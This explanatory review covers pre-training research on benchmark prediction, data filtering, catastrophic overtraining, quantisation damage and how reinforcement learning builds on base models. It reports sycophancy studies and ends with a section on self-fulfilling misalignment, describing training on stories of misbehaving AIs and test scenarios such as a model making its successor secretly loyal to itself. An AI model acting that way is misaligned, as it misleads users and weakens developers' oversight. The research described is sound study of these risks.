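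### Why most benchmark scores are hard to predict

How often does a benchmark score follow a predictable trend? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked 46 tasks using existing results and found that 39 per cent of them (18 tasks) did. The others failed in several ways:

- Some scores got worse as the loss improved.
- Some changed direction along the way.
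- Some showed no trend, or varied too much from model to model for any trend to be visible.
- Some stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

The 39 per cent figure depends on the models tested and the experimental setup. Many of these models were small, and a task that is too hard for every model in a set will show no trend, even if larger models would improve on it. Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly minor choices could change the results, including which text researchers used to measure the loss. One training corpus could look better than another on one validation set and worse on a different one.

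Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from pre-training loss, because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.20 to 0.30, which lowers the loss on that option by 0.41 nats. The model now gets the question right if the strongest wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.28, but still gets it wrong if that option rises to 0.35. Pre-training loss gives little direct information about how probability is shared among plausible wrong answers.

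Forecasters usually predict loss from compute and then the score from loss, which compounds the errors of the two steps. Fitting the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute avoids this and can extrapolate better, at least when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This resembles OpenAI's approach to HumanEval and has the same weakness on tasks where small models score no better than chance.

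### What the training data change

Two models can predict the same test text equally well and still have learned different things, because they trained on different text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' loss on one dataset with their loss on others, including benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data fell along nearly the same curve, even when they differed in size, optimiser settings or even architecture. Changing the pre-training data produced a different curve.

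Loss is therefore a fairly good guide to ability when comparing base models in a series trained on the same data, but a much poorer guide when comparing models from different series. Du and colleagues' results fit this, since their own models were trained on the same corpus. However, developers change the data with almost every new model.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) show how much the data alone can affect a model's capabilities. They had a language model rate web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to reduce a 15-trillion-token collection of web text to 1.3 trillion tokens. They then trained models of about 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either the full or the filtered collection, keeping the architecture and compute the same. Filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 per cent,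 and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent.

Gains from text selection are easy to mistake for progress in model design. When a new model beats an old one, the improvement may come from a better architecture, a better optimiser or better text, and only an experiment that changes one of them at a time can separate their contributions. A model trained on a corpus rich in textbooks also learns more of what exams cover and less of what the filter removed, so its exam scores can rise faster than its average loss on ordinary web pages would suggest.

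### Tasks on which larger models did worse

For a few years, some researchers thought that certain failures would grow with scale. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and *Inverse Scaling* describes the 11 that won prizes. In one, the model is told to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models had learned the saying better and were more likely to give the usual ending despite the instruction. In another, called hindsight neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was a good decision. The worked examples in the prompt all involve good bets that won and bad bets that lost, and larger models were more likely to answer based on the outcome alone.

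Many of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim et al., 2022) tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. A likely reason is that medium-sized models are capable enough to detect a misleading pattern, but only larger ones can avoid being misled by it. The contest still shows that it is risky to extrapolate a trend in either direction.

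Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seemed more worrying. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then asked a question that such a user would have a view on. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90 per cent of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. The increase with size was already present before reinforcement learning from human feedback, which did little to reduce it, so pre-training seemed to be responsible.

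Later tests did not support a general law that sycophancy rises with model size. The blogger nostalgebraist ran the same kind of questions on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found hardly any sycophancy at any size. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy rose with size in PaLM models and that instruction tuning increased it further, but that a short round of fine-tuning on artificial examples reduced it considerably. Sycophancy therefore depends on the data used in pre-training and later fine-tuning, and a model's size or loss is not enough to predict it.

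## Longer pre-training that leaves a model harder to fine-tune

More pre-training can lower a base model's loss but make it a worse assistant after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). It matters most for small, heavily overtrained models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that these models make the best use of compute when the budget covers running the model as well as training it.

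### The same fine-tuning from different checkpoints

Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its 3-trillion-token pre-training. They instruction-tuned each checkpoint on the same set of conversations from Anthropic, using the learning rate that gave that checkpoint the best instruction following, and averaged the results over three runs.

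The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on the science questions in ARC. Overall, it was about as good as the fine-tuned 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, which had half the pre-training. When the team trained the checkpoints to handle images, those with longer pre-training scored higher on image tasks but lost more of their other abilities.

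The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models did not show the effect at up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may not have been trained for long enough to show it. OLMo-1B began to get worse at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, whereas 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for the 7B models. If the effect depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, a fair test at 7B would need more than 17 trillion tokens.

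The comparison also mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of a lower learning rate, because all the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run whose learning rate was falling. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse, after brief fine-tuning, than models that completed a full learning-rate schedule in 20 or 40 billion tokens. A run planned for 2.3 trillion tokens would therefore produce a different model from the OLMo checkpoint, so this experiment does not show that 2.3 trillion tokens is the best length.

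### Progressive sensitivity

To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each run had its own learning rate schedule, which ended at zero.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" describes an experiment that added random noise of a fixed size to models' weights and measured their perplexity on web text. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pre-trained for longer, an effect the paper calls progressive sensitivity.

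In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and question answering, with a fixed learning rate. Fine-tuning moved the parameters about the same distance however long pre-training had been, but it raised perplexity on web text more in models pre-trained for longer. The extra damage therefore came from greater sensitivity to parameter changes.

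A modified model's loss is its base loss plus the damage. The base loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while the damage keeps growing, so the sum can follow a U-shaped curve. Springer and colleagues derive this for a two-layer linear network that learns the features of a task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the squared error by s². It also makes the weights larger, which amplifies any noise and adds ks to the error, where k depends on the amount of noise. A new feature therefore helps the noisy model only if s is greater than k. For k = 1 and three features with strengths 3, 2 and 0.5, the losses are (leaving out a constant):

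| Features learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base loss | 13.25 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Damage from noise | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Loss after noise | 13.25 | 7.25 | 5.25 | 5.5 |

With less noise, at k = 0.25, the last row would be 13.25, 5, 1.5 and 1.38, and the loss would not rise. In the small language models, too, more noise or a higher fine-tuning learning rate made the loss start rising after fewer pre-training tokens.

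A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can offset the extra sensitivity, provided the model still learns the new task. But in the 30-million-parameter models, perplexity on web text eventually rose with longer pre-training for four of the six datasets in the main results, even with the learning rate tuned for each task. On two of the six, performance on the fine-tuning task also got worse.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

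Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around a model's parameters. Near a minimum, moving one parameter by d raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss). A move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 if h is 2 and by about 0.05 if h is 10. A network's curvature varies by direction, so some researchers define sharpness as the largest curvature in any direction. Others use the sum of the curvatures for all the parameters, which determines how much a little random noise raises the loss on average.

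The learning rate η limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so if h is greater than 2/η, the parameters overshoot by more each time and move away. For example, the loss (w − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so any learning rate above 1 diverges. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit on h tenfold. Language models train on noisy batches with optimisers that adapt to curvature, so this limit may be only approximate for them.

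Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that catastrophic overtraining comes mainly from learning-rate decay, which lets the model move into sharper regions of the loss landscape, where fine-tuning does more damage. They argue that the number of tokens matters less.

Under most schedules, the learning rate falls as the token count rises, so their effects cannot be separated. Rofin and colleagues examined five models, two of which, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell only near the end. They estimated sharpness by how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. In both models, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to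 cause much more forgetting (loss of the base model's general abilities) at that point.

SmolLM3's constant phase lasted about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. OLMo-1B began to get worse at a lower ratio, so a high token count alone does not seem to be enough to make a model harder to fine-tune. Rofin and colleagues say they "technically cannot claim causality", since they only observed models that others had trained.

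Experiments that vary the learning-rate schedule also support this. Yano and colleagues found that models trained at a constant learning rate did better after fine-tuning than models whose rate decayed, despite having a higher loss before it. They then repeated the test with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The constant-rate model scored 0.7 points above the best decaying one after fine-tuning, and 1.4 points above it when they added 500 billion tokens of mid-training. In their original 1-billion-parameter runs, decay made the models two to three times as sharp, and sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71, across only a handful of schedules).

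The number of tokens probably still has some effect. In the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, the learning rate always fell to zero, and longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment does not fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more steps at low learning rates.

### Smaller steps and a gentler transition

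The learning rate has the opposite effect in fine-tuning, where lower rates are safer. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at different rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had changed more.

Rofin and colleagues' explanation is that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss, because a larger step starts to overshoot. Reaching a given loss in large steps therefore changes the model more than reaching it in small ones. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, later and sharper checkpoints behaved as if the rate were higher. They recommend the lowest rate that does not harm performance on the new task, but they compared training losses, not test results,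 so their experiments do not show how low that rate is.

Changing the fine-tuning data can also reduce the damage from overtraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reuses the OLMo-1B checkpoints but switches to instruction data gradually instead of abruptly. This reduced the damage, as did mixing some pre-training text into the fine-tuning data throughout. The original result therefore depends partly on a fine-tuning method that developers can improve.

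Other pre-training settings also affect fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay can produce a base model that performs worse before fine-tuning but better after it.

### Damage from quantisation

Developers often quantise a finished model, which means rounding its weights so they can be stored with fewer bits, to save memory and speed the model up. The rounding changes every weight slightly, much like adding noise, so it should reduce a more sensitive model's performance more.

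Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern in models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. They fitted the increase in loss from quantisation as

damage = K × D^0.51/N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight and K a constant. Doubling the data raises the damage by about 42 per cent, doubling the parameters lowers it by about 21 per cent, and removing one bit multiplies it by more than five.

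Since the base loss contains the usual data term B/D^β, the quantised model has its lowest loss when

βB/D^β = 0.51 × damage

Past a certain amount of pre-training data, more pre-training makes the quantised model worse. At 8 bits, the scaling law puts this threshold at an unrealistic amount of data. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, the damage becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

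In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trace most of this trend to the learning rate. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantisation rose early in training, stayed fairly flat through the long phase when the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply as the rate decayed. In the OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the damage grew slowly while the rate fell gently, then jumped when the rate fell steeply.

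They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and started the decay at different points, so that total training ranged from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The damage after decay was similar across these lengths. When they repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with the original cosine schedule, damage grew with the amount of data. With a constant-then-decay schedule, it grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million. Kumar and colleagues had checked their result with a linear schedule, but that schedule lowers the rate for nearly the whole run, so the check could not have revealed the problem.

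Averaging checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase is one way to avoid the damage. At full precision, the averaged 160-million-parameter model was slightly worse than the models trained with learning-rate decay, but after quantisation to 3 bits it had a lower loss than all of them.

### Pre-training for flatter minima

If sharpness causes the damage, training that avoids sharp minima should reduce it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters. Each update has three steps:

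1. Move the parameters a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Compute the gradient at that point.
3. Return to the original parameters and apply the gradient there.

Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 10, and another has a loss of 0.02 and a curvature of 1. Within a distance of 0.1, the loss rises to 0.05 around the first and 0.025 around the second, so SAM favours the second even though the loss at the minimum itself is higher.

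Watts and colleagues first trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They pre-trained the 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code to the same fine-tuning loss. Loss on pre-training text rose by 0.5 for the ordinary model and 0.1 for the SAM model, which is 80 per cent less forgetting. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pre-training tokens. It remained when they compared models with the same pre-training loss, so slower training does not fully explain the benefit.

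SAM needs two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the cost. The team therefore tried it only in the last part of training, when the learning rate decays. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B with 4 trillion tokens of pre-training and mid-trained it on 50 billion more, once with the standard optimiser and once with SAM. The extra gradients added only about 1 per cent to the total compute. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. It then lost less of its score than the standard model did:

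| Later change | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 40% |

The MusicPile result is unexplained. At 60 million parameters, MusicPile was one of the datasets where SAM helped most, so results from small models do not always carry over, even to 1 billion parameters.

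Simpler changes to the schedule also reduced forgetting in the small models. Spending 20 per cent of training on learning-rate decay gave the lowest base loss, but spending 5 per cent, the shortest period tried, gave the least forgetting. A higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, even where it raised the base loss. These experiments changed the schedule directly, so they support the causal claim that Rofin and colleagues could not make.

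Sharpness is only a partial explanation, because the curvature formula is accurate only for small changes to a model's weights. Springer and colleagues found that large changes raised the loss by much more than curvature predicted, while Watts and colleagues found that the formula usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning on code. Curvature therefore helps predict which model will forget more, but gives a poor estimate of how much.

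### How far the evidence reaches larger models

The mechanism probably operates in larger models too. As the learning rate decayed, sharpness rose in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus and quantisation damage rose in a 32-billion-parameter model. Yano and colleagues found that avoiding decay helped more at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

The evidence for the stronger claim, that further pre-training makes the finished model worse, comes from models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Large models are usually trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B's 2,500. Olmo 3 32B has about 170, so further pre-training seems unlikely to make the finished model worse. Smaller commercial models are closer to OLMo-1B's ratio. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has nearly 1,900.

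Even so, the ratio may not be a safe guide at larger sizes. In the quantisation law, the exponent for data is larger than the exponent for parameters, so the damage would be about 1.5 times as large in a model ten times bigger with the same ratio. Kumar and colleagues warn against relying on their exact constants, and the learning-rate schedule affected their fit, so this calculation is a reason to be cautious about the ratio rather than a forecast of the damage.

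Almost all the fine-tuning evidence also comes from supervised training. Neither Springer and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues tested reinforcement learning. For large models, it is reasonable to expect later training to erase some of the gain from a lower base loss, but not all of it. Because models with almost the same benchmark scores can respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning, it helps to fine-tune several candidate checkpoints before choosing one, which takes fairly little compute.

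## What reinforcement learning can draw from a pre-trained model

Reinforcement learning explains most of the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, whose base models had almost the same loss. It may have created new abilities in o3, or it may have brought out abilities that the model already had from pre-training. If it only brings out existing abilities, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a developer could in principle find that limit beforehand.

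Most research on this question uses mathematics and coding problems, because a program can check the answers.

### Solving a problem once in many attempts

Researchers usually compare a base model with its reinforcement-trained version by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

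1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 2 per cent, the chance of solving it at least once is 18 per cent in 10 independent attempts and 99.4 per cent in 256. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a count of the problems the model can solve at all.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent, and training changes these figures to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

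*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the paper's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

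The base models also assigned high probability to the solutions that their reinforcement-trained versions wrote, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on solutions written by that stronger model) beat its base model at every number of attempts.

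### Objections to pass@k

Lucky guesses don't explain the result, though they can produce correct answers. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the reinforcement-trained model for 23. The same trend appeared in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

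A more serious objection is that pass@k has no natural limit on the number of attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts will look unsolvable in 97 per cent of tests with 256 attempts. Given enough attempts, however, a model that gives every token some probability would write any solution, so the claim that the base model "already contains" it becomes trivial. A user who sees only one answer also has good reason to call a rise in the success rate from 2 to 60 per cent a new ability.

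In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, but with 256 attempts per problem, the models with and without it both scored about 61 per cent.

They then let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These replacements, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent on its own. However, forcing "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of reconsidering, cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent. Three quarters of the useful replacements were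 ordinary changes of wording, so the gain depends on which words are changed and where.

This complicates the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making its most likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening directly, using a sampling method that favours high-probability responses. It recovered 18 to 27 per cent of the gain on an easier benchmark and produced no consistent gain on AIME. The hybrid of the two models also solved 67.5 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore seems to understate how useful its choices are, perhaps because its responses are so alike. In 16 attempts at a problem, it produced about 3 different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model.

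### One answer format displaces the others

It is easier to see what reinforcement learning takes from pre-training when the contents of the pre-training data are known exactly. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) pre-trained models from scratch on mathematical text plus up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. Solutions are written in simple code in TinyGSM, in another style of code in OpenMathInstruct1, and in ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. The paper then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers.

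Within the first pass through those problems, a 150-million-parameter model went from using a mixture of formats to using TinyGSM's almost exclusively, and its accuracy rose most during the same period. A 1-billion-parameter model with the same pre-training data settled on ordinary language instead, although that had been its rarest format and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in words, while the smaller one depended on the more rigid code.

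Reinforcement learning does not always make a model settle on the most accurate format. One small model began with 62 per cent of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 per cent in TinyGSM's, yet it settled on TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training produced similar starting shares, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and ended up less accurate. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model preserved some variety with little loss of accuracy.

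Format explains only part of the improvement. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone, the 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained with all three datasets rose from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. A model whose worked problems all came from TinyGSM rose from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent. The model with all three datasets had seen problems like those in MATH-500 during pre-training, so reinforcement learning on easy problems seems to have strengthened skills it already had.

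### Checking and backtracking

Different base models can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

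Before training, Qwen already checked intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. To find out whether this caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on worked examples containing these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning:

| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with checking, backtracking and other habits | Similar to Qwen or better |
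| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty or filler reasoning | About 30–35% |

The filler result rules out longer answers as the explanation. It is more surprising that the wrong solutions worked, but this makes sense if the examples only have to show the model how to search. Reinforcement learning can then reward the searches that reach correct answers.

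The habits can also come from continued pre-training. The team selected web pages about mathematics that showed these habits, rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Training on a control set of the same size, made from pages with few of these habits, brought little improvement. Trial and error helps more in Countdown than in most tasks, so other habits may matter elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that a very small amount of text can determine how much a model gains from later training.

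### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt's effect on training depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average)/standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each other attempt is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 2 per cent success rate, about one group of eight in seven contains at least one correct attempt, compared with about one in 1,250 when the success rate is 0.01 per cent.

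In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested what this means for new abilities. They pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

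On problems within the pre-training range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, however, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. The model had learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains.

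The operations themselves had to come from pre-training. Another experiment varied how often pre-training included two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting when these problems made up 0.1 per cent of the data or less, but succeeded at 1 per cent, even on problems with 20 operations. With total compute held fixed, combining reinforcement learning with mid-training on the 11-to-14-operation problems beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

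*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in chess, using more realistic data. The researchers pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in chess moves, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, therefore hardly changed in the larger models, and more pre-training often raised it further than more reinforcement learning did.

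Pre-training loss predicted how well these models played after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pre-training also improved faster. Both results held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. A better base model therefore starts reinforcement learning at a higher level and gains more from it.

Longer training may extend what a model can do. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from the original model comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL, a method for prolonged training, periodically replaces the original model in that penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite its success on artificial reasoning tasks where base models do badly, which fits their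 own finding that the gains come on tasks that pre-training covered only lightly.

A teacher's solutions can help reinforcement learning make use of problems that a model can almost never solve alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Much of the gain probably came from the teacher's solutions, since distillation alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

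Amplification therefore describes ordinary training well when the base model already solves the tasks occasionally. The description fails when training includes problems the model can barely solve and harder problems require the same skills in new combinations. Even then, reinforcement learning depends on pre-training for the component skills. The controlled experiments used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning can achieve by combining skills in the largest models, which receive far more training of this kind, on far more varied tasks.

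### Putting reasoning and specialist data in early

If reinforcement learning depends so much on what the base model can already do, developers may gain by moving some post-training data into pre-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pre-trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model's data contained only general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from worked questions and answers. All four were then fine-tuned on reasoning examples and trained with reinforcement learning.

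The models with early reasoning data started ahead, and their lead grew at each stage, reaching 19 per cent on the hardest benchmarks. The general model did not catch up even with more intensive fine-tuning. Data variety mattered most in pre-training, while data quality mattered most in fine-tuning. Adding a small set of high-quality solutions to a varied pre-training mixture made little difference in tests of the base model, but it produced an extra 4 per cent gain after fine-tuning.

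This experiment does not fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion, more than the 4.8 million fine-tuning examples could have contained, so some of the advantage may come from seeing more worked problems.

Experiments with scarce specialist text provide a cleaner test, though they use supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The text came from three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. One set of 1-billion-parameter models were trained on a collection only during fine-tuning. Another set were also trained on it throughout pre-training, where it made up as much as 5 per cent of the 200 billion tokens and was repeated up to 33 times.

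Early mixing lowered the final loss on specialist text by 0.8 to 2.0 per cent and reduced forgetting of general text. It also let models match the best result achieved without it using 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter one that had seen proofs only in fine-tuning. Mixing general text into fine-tuning did not close the gap. Early mixing probably helps because the general text surrounding each repeat in pre-training limits memorisation, whereas a model fine-tuned only on specialist text overfits within a few passes. But the benefit depends on having enough specialist text. With only 3 million tokens of it, long pre-training repeated the text so often that early mixing could make the fine-tuned model worse.

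## Text about AI in the training data and how the model then behaves

Pre-training can affect how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Developers usually tell a finished model that it is an AI assistant, and by then it has read a great deal about AIs, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. If the model has learned to expect that an AI will deceive people or resist being shut down, it may do so itself. This is the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. (A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users intend, and aligned when it acts as they intend.)

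Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They use the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

### Four models with different text about AI

The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The models differed in what they read about AI:

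- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, a keyword list removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pre-training data. Repeats of the remaining text filled the gap.
- The third model read the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents (written by language models) in which AIs misbehave.
- The fourth read the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic text in which AIs behave well.

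To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the current model's values.

The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. They included news articles, research papers and science fiction, with about 2,800 documents per question in each direction, or some 2 million tokens. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they served as a held-out test. The team asked every question in eight versions, with different wording and both orders of the options.

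The table shows the percentage of the time that each model chose the misaligned action. It also includes models trained on the synthetic documents only during mid-training, or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. The post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

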